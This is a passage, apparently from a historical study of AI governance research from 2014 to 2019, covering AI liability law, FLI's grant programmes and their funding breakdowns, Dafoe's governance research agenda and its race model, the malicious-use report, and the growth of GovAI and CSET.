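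The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, it sets a threshold of computing power, as Scherer had suggested for tests, but it counts the computation used to train the model. The EU has set up an AI Office, which does some of the work that Calo and the Parliament wanted from a specialised agency.

A 2024 EU directive also extends strict product liability to software, so a person hurt by defective AI must prove the defect but not that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Neither the EU nor the US Congress has adopted Scherer's proposal to reduce liability for certified AI. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the government authorises self-driving cars, but authorisation adds to the company's duties. The company must answer for how the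 car drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences.

The United States has no robotics commission and no FDA for algorithms. In 2023 it created an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models and develop standards. The institute is part of NIST, one of the existing bodies that Calo rejected in favour of a new one. The FDA itself has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Since 2022 Congress has let it approve a plan for future software changes along with the device, which partly addresses the problem of updates. New York City requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools. The audits use the same ratio as Tutt's 20% standard, but the city sets no pass mark.

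No country treats robots as electronic persons. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that forbid granting it to AI.

### Lawyers and the safety agendas

Calo could not have cited any of the agendas in September 2014, because none had come out. Scherer cited only one, MIRI's first technical agenda, which he used alongside an article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom to support the claim that human values are almost impossible to define precisely. He thanked Muehlhauser and Dewey for comments on his drafts, but did not cite the research-priorities document, which Dewey had helped to write. Tutt cited none of the agendas. He cited a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on how different AI might be from human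 minds, and the LessWrong wiki for a definition of the singularity, which he thought was probably a long way off.

The agendas cited the lawyers more often than the lawyers cited them, since both the research-priorities document and "Concrete Problems" cite Calo. The lawyers' proposals did not depend on the agendas, and it is hard to argue that the agendas held them back. Scherer's acknowledgements show that a lawyer interested in advanced AI could get advice from the people who wrote about its dangers.

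In 2017 Ryan Calo published *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap*, a guide for policymakers to subjects such as fairness, the use of force, safety, privacy and jobs. A short section near the end discusses what he called the AI apocalypse. Calo did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he thought that too much attention to the possibility could distract policymakers from harms already happening.

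Because of that opinion, few legal scholars worked on the most advanced systems. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) reviewed the debate over regulating AI as a technology in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and found that computer scientists and technologists had dominated it, while legal scholarship had offered little. This understates the contribution of Scherer and Tutt, who had both proposed an agency for AI in general.

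## Who paid for governance research, 2015 to 2018

The research-priorities document has only about 100 words on general policy questions, but they led to a $1.5 million grant from the programme that Musk financed in January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the document "became the basis for our beneficial AI research grant program". The programme is therefore a good test of whether including a question in an agenda led to funding for research on it.

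### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in the first round. Its call for proposals for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* repeated many of the document's questions for lawyers and economists almost word for word.

FLI's largest grants, of $500,000 to $2 million, were for new research centres, which it wanted only for AI policy. Each centre would choose which policies to study and the criteria for judging them. FLI suggested the six criteria in the document. Most of the work would be comparing the policies, using forecasts of how AI would develop under each one.

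FLI expected to spend very roughly 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, depending on the applications. It gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable. This probably put studies of topics such as drones and privacy at a disadvantage.

Nearly 300 applicants asked FLI for $105 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it evenly over three years, so, as Open Philanthropy explained, FLI could not use the whole sum if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy also worried that attention to the field might lead to counterproductive regulation, but it expected grants like this to make such regulation less likely on balance.

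### Where the money went

FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July 2015. Its annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. The table groups the awards by main subject and shows each amount in thousands of dollars.

| Group | Awards, by lead researcher ($ thousands) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Russell 343, Rossi 275, Liang 255, Ermon 250, Fallenstein 250, Evans 227, Conitzer 200, Dietterich 200, Parkes 200, Platzer 200, Veloso 200, Weld 200, Steunebrink 197, Ziebart 134, Li 122, Aiken 101, Ouyang 100, Rubinstein 99, Herd 98, Christiano 50, Weller 50, Kumar 37, Sotala 20 | $3,806,883 | 57% |
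| Strategic | Bostrom 1,500, Cotton-Barratt 120, Baum 100, Grace 49, Selman 25 | $1,793,930 | 27% |
| Law and ethics | Wallach 180, Roff 137, Wooldridge 125, Asaro 117 | $558,892 | 8% |
| Economics | Wellman 200, Webb 76, Vardi 69 | $345,318 | 5% |
| Training | Salamon 112, Steinhardt 88 | $199,807 | 3% |

Strategy, law, ethics and economics together received 40% of the money. A few projects could be classified differently. David Parkes of Harvard, for example, applied economic theory to groups of AI systems, and counting his project as economics would raise the share to 43%. Bart Selman of Cornell used the theory of computation to forecast superhuman AI, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan simulated trading software. Counting both projects as technical would lower the share from 40% to 37%.

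Bostrom's centre received 22% of the programme's money, which was more than half of the non-technical funding. Non-technical projects received 23% of the rest. The other eleven non-technical awards averaged about $109,000, compared with $166,000 for the technical ones. The two projects closest to law, Peter Asaro's and Roff's, together received less than 4% of the programme's money.

Many of the awards were small because FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Five winners received between $98,000 and $101,000. Open Philanthropy suspected this advice had helped drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions. The advice probably did less harm in law, where researchers need little besides time.

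The people behind the technical agendas also took part in the programme. Russell received the largest project grant, and Fallenstein received $250,000 to work on MIRI's problems. Christiano and Steinhardt won awards a year before "Concrete Problems" came out. Dewey helped to run the competition, and Amodei sat on the review panel. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the funder disclosed that several of its staff were friends or former colleagues of applicants. The field was so small that it would have been hard to find knowledgeable reviewers who didn't know any of the candidates.

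### Four non-technical projects

Bostrom proposed a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and companies before AI surpassed people at most tasks. In his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he argued that policy has often lagged behind powerful technologies such as nuclear fission. He wanted to start early because safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place. The centre opened in 2016 as the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. That year Bostrom published a report on the strategic implications of openness in AI development.

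Asaro, of the New School in New York, worked on the gap in liability for unforeseeable harm that Calo and Scherer had described. He planned to distinguish between causing a harm, being legally responsible for it and being morally to blame, which people often confuse. He would then survey existing liability law and recommend policies in a book. In March 2016 he presented *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* at a symposium at Stanford. FLI's list of early publications includes the paper but not the book.

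Roff wanted to define "meaningful human control" over weapons. Governments had begun using the phrase in talks at the United Nations without agreeing on what it meant. The vagueness suited diplomats but gave weapon designers no guidance. She planned a framework for designers and policymakers and a free database of existing semi-autonomous weapons, so that people could see how much control armies already kept. An organisation called Article 36 would pass the results to diplomats. FLI's list of academic papers includes nothing by Roff, but such a list would probably omit a database and policy briefs.

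Baum's team at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute set out to model how people might build superintelligence and what could prevent a disaster. They planned to use fault trees, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. To take invented numbers, if there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 40% chance that its safety measures then fail, and a 50% chance that nobody can stop it after that, the chance of disaster is the product of the three, or 10%. If a law requiring better safety measures halved the chance that they fail, the chance of disaster would fall to 5%.

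A model like this lets a researcher compare a law with a technical safety measure on one scale, which few people were attempting in 2015. But nobody had data for the probabilities, so the comparison depends on guesses. GCRI's *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project* names Roman Yampolskiy as a team member. FLI's list includes two of his 2016 papers. One classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous, and the other, written with Federico Pistono, describes how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. He had no grant of his own from FLI, so both papers probably came from Baum's project.

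### Open Philanthropy's review

A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published a review of the programme. Dewey, by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy might have paid for another nine itself.

The review was less favourable about six policy and strategy projects, which it did not name. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of them would have gone ahead without the programme, and unlikely that Open Philanthropy itself would have wanted to fund them directly. It had looked at them only briefly and had little confidence in this judgement. The projects may have been weak, or reviewers who mostly knew machine learning may have been unable to recognise good legal or political research.

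Another eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy thought these grantees would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without FLI's money. Some of these grants probably funded strategic projects.

In total, FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy also looked for effects on other funders and found two uncertain examples, both in technical research. Russell had pressed the US National Science Foundation to use language like FLI's in a call for proposals, and a military research programme on explainable AI might have had some connection to the publicity. Open Philanthropy mentioned no similar change among funders of law or social science.

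### Farquhar's tally

Sebastian Farquhar estimated the spending of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives his totals, and the figures in the strategy column are sums of his estimates for individual organisations.

| Year | All AI safety | Strategy research | Strategy's share |
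|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $0.80 million | 46% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $0.93 million | 28% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.50 million | 23% |

Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his own estimates give about 60%. Roughly half of that growth came from FLI's smaller projects. Either way, strategy grew more slowly than the field as a whole.

Company salaries exaggerate the fall in strategy's share of spending. Farquhar assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, and several people had moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised spending without adding researchers. Even without the companies, though, the share fell from 46% in 2014 to 30% in 2016.

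Farquhar's explanation was that the "pipeline" for non-technical work, the route by which people enter it, was harder to specify and improve than the technical one. He suggested a doctoral or master's course in AI strategy and policy. His explanation supports the claim that the technical agendas drew money towards their own subjects, because publishing a list of problems is one way to specify a pipeline. But Farquhar did not mention the agendas as a cause, and his explanation would also fit if governance questions were simply harder to state.

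The same difficulty came up in a mathematical model of how money and people produce progress on safety, built by Max Dalton, a colleague of the FLI grantee Owen Cotton-Barratt. According to Cotton-Barratt's interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, technical research is generally easier to track in such a model than strategic work. A funder who wanted measurable results would therefore have had a reason to prefer technical projects even without a published agenda.

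### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Farquhar excluded research on near-term AI policy, which was about to receive much more money. On 10 January 2017, donors announced a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, promised $10 million each. The Knight Foundation promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta promised $1 million each. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the donors created the fund because they thought engineers should not be the only people shaping AI.

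The fund's first awards came to $7.6 million, more than FLI's whole 2015 round, and none of the projects was about superintelligence. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, $5.9 million went to the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, for work on news and information quality, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. Access Now, for example, would help data protection authorities apply the GDPR, including its rules on explaining decisions.

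The $27 million was more than two and a half times Farquhar's forecast of $10.5 million for all AI safety work in 2017, though the donors would spend it over more than one year. So whether governance research was short of money depends on what counts as governance. Research on the AI that companies and courts were already using had wealthy supporters who didn't need an AI safety agenda to fund it, while research on governing far more capable systems still depended on a handful of donors.

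### FLI's second round and Open Philanthropy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its next round in 2018 with a narrower call. Its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* gave the focus as "technical research or other projects" that would help make AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy had also given FLI $100,000, which it said was mainly for running a call for technical research. FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) states that 181 teams requested $47 million and competed for $2 million. Despite the narrower call, FLI awarded $276,000, about 14% of the money, to Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme.

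Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant to FHI that year was far larger than either FLI round, although it paid for much besides governance. The funder did not support Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, until 2019. It later explained, in Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that there were few obvious things to fund when it began. In *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from MIRI, wrote that it had already described some of its priorities for technical work but had not yet said much about governance. He added that few people in AI governance shared its focus on "transformative AI", meaning systems that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

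### What grant totals can show

FLI's grants are good evidence that an agenda can influence a funder. FLI's staff based the call for proposals on the document, and most of the document's non-technical topics received at least one grant, including jobs, financial markets, liability, weapons and professional ethics. Privacy was in both the document and the call, but no winner worked mainly on it. The length of a passage did not reliably predict its effect. Economics, law and ethics fill a fifth of the document and received about 13% of the money, while the two general policy questions fill 2% and led to the creation of Bostrom's centre.

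The totals are much weaker evidence that the agenda changed what researchers did. Russell and colleagues had cited Roff's work on weapons before FLI paid her to continue it. The agenda may have mostly recorded what she and others already wanted to study. The reviewers may also have preferred computer science, or few lawyers may have applied. FLI published the winners' subjects but did not break down the $105 million that applicants requested, and it kept the rejected proposals confidential.

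Comparing the totals for different subjects is also misleading, because legal research is cheap. Asaro's project cost less than half of what Farquhar assumed a company spent on one safety researcher in a year. Farquhar's tally does not include the work of Scherer and Tutt, who were practising lawyers, though their proposals for regulating AI were more detailed than anything in the agendas.

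## How AI governance became a research field, 2016 to 2018

In 2015, when an FLI grant funded Bostrom's strategy centre, students who wanted to work on the governance of very advanced AI had no courses to take and hardly any potential thesis supervisors. By 2018 the subject had a name, a long list of open questions, about a dozen researchers at Oxford, and new conferences that accepted papers on it.

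### Strategy papers at Oxford

FHI's researchers had worked on parts of the subject for years. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to finish the first very powerful AI, where a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that the chance of disaster can rise with more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about who is ahead.

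The paper came out in 2016 in *AI & Society*, a journal founded in 1987. Miles Brundage, who worked at FHI while finishing a doctorate, discusses the journal in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Neither *AI & Society* nor *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, founded in 1992, became central to the debate on governing AI, and he suspects this was because few people felt any urgency.

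Bostrom's paper on openness applied similar reasoning to publishing. He thought openness was mostly good in the short term, but that a leading laboratory would shrink its lead by publishing its code and science, and might then have no time for precautions that slow it down. He was more confident that sharing safety methods and stating goals openly were good.

Bostrom then worked with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, also of FHI, on what people should want from policy once superintelligence is possible. They asked in which direction that prospect should move a policymaker, whatever that person's starting point, rather than what the ideal policy would be. For example, everyone on Earth would be exposed to the risk, and the gains might be so large that a small share of them could make everyone better off. Both are reasons to care more about sharing than before. Dafoe later picked out security and autonomy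 as the two most important principles and noted that they conflict. Preventing a disaster might require close surveillance of AI projects everywhere, which few free countries would welcome.

### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale who studied the causes of war. He told his story in a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. He had wanted to study AI since he was an undergraduate, but planned to wait until he had tenure. When friends worried about AI, he used to tell them there was still time, because machines couldn't beat people at Go. After DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016, he contacted Bostrom.

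The group's starting date depends on what one counts: GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* dates its work to 2016, while Sandberg's history has Dafoe joining FHI and starting the programme in 2017. Dafoe's move was gradual. For a talk at Stanford in January 2018, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018) still introduced him as an assistant professor at Yale who was "beginning research" on the international politics of AI. By the time the podcast came out that May, he was directing the Center for the Governance of AI at FHI.

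He estimated that it had almost a dozen people. Besides Flynn and Brundage, the early members included Ben Garfinkel, who worked on security, and Jeffrey Ding, who published a study of China's AI strategy in March 2018. Jade Leung was writing a doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each matured.

Dafoe thought the field was about two years behind technical AI safety. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, several people had said that AI strategy was where AI safety had been at the time of the Puerto Rico meeting. Safety had been such an awkward subject then that, according to one story, a doctoral student and supervisor met in Puerto Rico, neither having known that the other was interested in it. Dafoe explained the lag by saying that AI researchers were closer to the problem than social scientists and officials,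 and so saw it first.

This explanation doesn't require the technical agendas to have held anything back. But Dafoe did mention research agendas, along with the involvement of top laboratories, as a sign that the safety field was flourishing, and he was writing an agenda for his own field at the time.

The field's name was still unsettled. In the interview Dafoe used "AI strategy", "AI governance" and "AI politics" for roughly the same thing. In the Stanford talk he used "AI governance" for both the whole problem and one of its three parts. By August he had renamed that part "AI ideal governance", which left "AI governance" free for the field.

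### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe circulated a first draft of *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and issued the 53-page version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He defined the AI governance problem as working out which global rules and institutions would give people the best chance of building and using "advanced AI" for good. By "advanced" he meant systems much more capable than those of 2018. His field was therefore narrower than Calo and Scherer's, and Uber's test car would mostly fall outside it.

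He wrote for people who prioritise extreme risks, including effective altruists, and named four: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they care about. In a footnote he suggested dividing all the work needed to make AI beneficial into AI safety and AI governance. MIRI had described the same split between technical and other work in 2014, but now someone was working on the non-technical part.

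The two sides were still in contact. In his own list, Dafoe thanked Soares, Yudkowsky, Amodei, Olah and Dewey for comments or related work. Each of the four lists from 2014 to 2016 had at least one author among these five. He also thanked international relations scholars and Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary.

Unlike FLI in its survey, Dafoe gave references with most of his questions and said which disciplines each part needed. He still warned that the document could feel like a "firehose" and that getting up to speed might take several months. He declined to rank the questions and advised readers to choose based on how important, tractable and neglected a question was and how well it suited their skills, or to start with whatever interested them most.

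He explained the three parts by comparing the problem to planning a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan. The three parts depend on one another.

#### What will safety cost?

The technical landscape includes forecasts of what AI will be able to do and the cost of making it safe. According to Dafoe, optimists expect precautions to add 1% to 10% to the cost of developing a system, measured in money, time or whatever matters most. Others expect 10% to 100%, and pessimists expect more than 100%.

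Suppose a company needs 24 months to develop a system and its closest rival is six months behind. Precautions that add 5% to the development time delay the system by about five weeks, so the company stays ahead. If they add 50%, the delay is a year, and the rival overtakes the company unless it is equally careful. If they add 200%, the delay is four years, which no company would accept unless its rivals did the same.

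In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine learning researchers, Dafoe distinguished safety work that engineers can do in parallel with development from work that has to wait until the end. If engineers could do the whole 50% in parallel, the company would spend more money but might lose no time.

If making AI systems safe takes little extra time and money, lawsuits and ordinary regulation might be enough. If it takes a lot of both and can only be done at the end of development, governments would need some way to make every competitor wait until the work is finished. Political scientists need engineers' help to find out which is true.

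#### Is a close race more dangerous?

In the part on AI politics, Dafoe asked whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, and whether this conclusion is robust. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives a clear answer for the simple case of two teams that know each other's abilities.

Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. The team with the higher value of skill minus precaution finishes first. The leader's advantage in skill is Δ. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

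If the leader chooses precaution s, the other team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose at most Δ/e without giving its rival a reason to take fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the advantage is at least as large as the enmity.

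| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's precaution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In this model, doubling the lead and halving the enmity are equally effective. A government could try to increase its country's lead, for example by restricting exports, but this might also increase the enmity. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued in 2019 that export controls have usually worked poorly for technologies with both civilian and military uses.

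Dafoe had good reason to doubt that the result was robust. He cited a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that there is a single race with one winner and that precautions only slow a team down, but a company that sells to hospitals, for example, might gain customers by being careful.

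Their finding about information implies that an inspection could make the race worse if it told each side how capable the other's systems were. Dafoe asked whether it might be possible to separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could check its objectives without revealing its capabilities.

#### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Ideal governance is about what people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe suggested settling how to share the wealth from AI while nobody knows who will own it.

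Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of earning $10 trillion from advanced AI, and only one will. If they promise beforehand to share the money equally, each is certain to get $1 trillion. The expected amount is the same, and most people would prefer the certainty. Once one company has won, it would have to give up $9 trillion under the same deal, so nobody could negotiate it then.

Sharing would also make the race safer. If each company earned as much from a rival's success as from its own, enmity in the model would fall to zero and no company would gain by cutting corners on safety. In practice, some enmity would remain because companies and governments also want power and prestige. A company that believed it was far ahead would refuse to sign a sharing agreement, and a winner might break its promise.

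Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and four colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, which proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a substantial part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe also wrote a report on legal tools for agreements that have to survive such upheaval. Nobody had done this work in 2018, when Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed part of both his document and the field.

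### The report on malicious use

The field's first large joint publication, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), appeared six months before the agenda. It came out of a workshop that FHI and CSER had organised in Oxford a year earlier, in February 2017, for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" has 26 authors. Seven had posts at FHI, four at CSER and three at OpenAI. The others came from universities, think tanks, the security company Endgame, Open Philanthropy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Many had already worked on AI safety or policy. Amodei and Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete Problems", Roff and Yampolskiy had worked on projects from FLI's first round, and Bryson had argued against legal personhood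 for robots.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote, was about accidents. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage and colleagues, covers deliberate harm using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" sorted attacks into digital, physical and political ones. Its best example is spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to one person. A criminal who studies a victim for an hour can write a convincing email but reaches few people this way, while one who sends a million identical emails convinces almost none of the recipients. Software that studies each victim and writes each message removes that trade-off, so people who were never worth an hour of a criminal's time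 become targets.

Two of the four main recommendations are about the relationship between policymakers and technical researchers:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses, and should avoid impeding research unless the benefits justify it.
- Researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously when they choose what to study, and should warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
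- The AI community should borrow methods from fields with more experience of such problems, above all computer security.
- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society, businesses, ethicists and the public.

People at the workshop worried about a vicious circle. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear bad rules or damage to their field's reputation may avoid the subject, and then policymakers learn even less. This is plausible, but the authors reported it as a concern and did not try to measure it.

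The four recommendations are general, and would help a civil servant decide whom to consult but not what law to draft. Brundage and colleagues said they mainly wanted to draw attention to subjects for further study, and their list of these is more specific. It includes security features built into AI chips, monitoring of the hardware, data and talent that go into AI, and "red teaming", in which an organisation has its own experts attack its systems to find weaknesses.

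The most contentious suggestion was that AI researchers might sometimes delay or withhold publication. Computer security researchers already had a similar custom of reporting a software flaw privately to its maker and publishing it after the maker had fixed it. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe later argued that the analogy might not hold. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but publishing AI research may not. A company can fix a faulty program within weeks, whereas people can't quickly learn to recognise a fake voice.

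The immediate effect on researchers seems to have been small. Brundage himself wrote that scholarly discussion of such misuse had apparently not changed publication norms directly. Those norms began to change faster in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

### Groups with other roots

Many people who worked on governing AI had no connection with FHI and were not thinking about superintelligence. AI Now began as an event in New York in July 2016 and became an institute at New York University in November 2017. Its founders, Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google, studied the effects of systems already in use. In 2016 Crawford and Calo made the complaint about distant risks that Calo repeated in his 2017 guide.

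The two centres at Cambridge were closer to FHI. CSER studied threats to human survival in general. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in October 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. It had a wider remit and also employed philosophers and historians to study present-day AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at both.

Research on fairness in machine learning developed separately. A yearly workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency began in 2014, and the first full conference met in New York in February 2018. One of the field's best-known results, by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro in 2016, shows how a technical definition can change who bears a cost. Suppose a bank's software approves loans for 80 of 100 people in a large group who would repay, but for only 50 of 100 such people in a small group. Hardt and his colleagues' standard, equality of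 opportunity, requires the same approval rate for people who would repay in both groups.

The bank can meet the rule by lowering its threshold for the small group, but it will then lend to more people who default. To avoid those losses, it has to get better at judging which borrowers in that group will repay. The rule therefore shifts the burden of the bank's poor predictions from reliable borrowers in the small group to the bank. Dafoe included a page of this paper in his slides for machine learning researchers.

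The first conference on AI, Ethics and Society, which grew out of a workshop run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also met in February 2018, in New Orleans. The groups mixed there. Dafoe's agenda cites two papers from the conference, including one by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave on the danger of describing AI development as a race. By the end of 2019, according to GovAI's report for that year, the conference had accepted six papers by members or affiliates of Dafoe's group for its next meeting, including one about the supposed conflict between near-term and long-term concerns.

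Brundage assessed all these efforts together, using a framework from the study of responsible innovation. He judged that the AI community explored too few possible futures, did not examine its own assumptions enough, consulted too narrow a range of people and changed little in response to what it learned. His sharpest complaint was that conferences and reports had multiplied but had done little to change how anyone developed AI.

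### Governments want advice

The US government sought advice on AI before Dafoe's group had any to offer. Between May and July 2016, the White House held a series of public workshops with universities and other partners. The first, on law and governance, was at the University of Washington, where Calo taught. Carnegie Mellon University hosted one on safety and control, and the last was the New York event that became AI Now.

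In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 23 recommendations included bringing senior technical experts into agencies' decisions about regulating AI products and having the government monitor AI progress in other countries. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* also considered superintelligence and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. A second report, published in December, was about automation and jobs. Both reports dealt with many of the same topics as the short-term part of the research-priorities document. The administration that commissioned them left office in January 2017.

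Other governments followed with national strategies. Canada announced C$125 million for AI research in March 2017, and Japan published a plan the same month. In July 2017 China set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. France and Britain announced plans in spring 2018. Most of these strategies were about research funding, talent and industry, so they created more demand for advice on economic competition than on safety.

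They also made the idea of an AI race more popular. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and many newspapers repeated it. When Wiblin and Harris asked Dafoe about AI races, he pointed out that Putin had been commenting off the cuff on children's science projects. Putin had also said that Russia would share its AI with the world. Dafoe worried that governments may start racing merely because each believes the others are. Even a government that considers AI unimportant has to respond to a rival that considers it important.

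In the abstract of his January 2018 Stanford talk, Dafoe complained that leaders were asking for guidance while scholarly attention to AI remained "negligible". That was an exaggeration if the work of lawyers and fairness researchers counts, but it was fair for the questions he cared about most, such as what two rival governments could agree on and how each could check the other's compliance.

### CSET and GovAI after 2018

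In January 2019 Georgetown University founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to give American policymakers that kind of help. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, about eight times the size of FLI's first round of grants. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence services, and had once worked at FHI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the malicious-use report, moved from Open Philanthropy to be CSET's director of strategy.

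CSET started with subjects that Congress could act on immediately, such as visa rules for AI experts, without having a view on superintelligence. Two of its first reports were about training AI workers in the United States and keeping foreign ones there. Remco Zwetsloot, who was also doing a doctorate with Dafoe's group, co-wrote both.

GovAI, as the Oxford group was known by then, remained much smaller. In 2019 it had a core team of seven, plus sixteen affiliates, and published a survey of 2,000 Americans' views on AI. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which grew out of the $27 million fund of 2017. The Initiative's donors had concentrated on present-day AI, but their money also supported GovAI's work on much more powerful systems. GovAI's first summer fellowship drew more than 250 applications for five places, which suggests that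 by 2019 the field lacked places and supervisors rather than interested people.

After GovAI left Oxford in 2021, Dafoe moved to DeepMind and Garfinkel became GovAI's director. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in a year, and 74 people held three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Former fellows and visitors went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. In October 2026, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presented another cohort's projects.

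GovAI's research has also become more concrete. Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. In his estimate, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate reached similar middle values but were very uncertain, so the figures are better for comparing policies than for predicting deaths. Baum's team had attempted this kind of calculation for superintelligence in 2015, with much less evidence.

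## Policy and ethics teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, 2016 to 2019

Dafoe's group at Oxford could study AI companies but had no say in what those companies built. From about 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI, the two laboratories that most openly aimed at human-level AI, began to employ policy and ethics staff. These staff could talk to the engineers every day and see models before anyone outside did, but they worked for the companies whose decisions they were supposed to question.

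### DeepMind's ethics board

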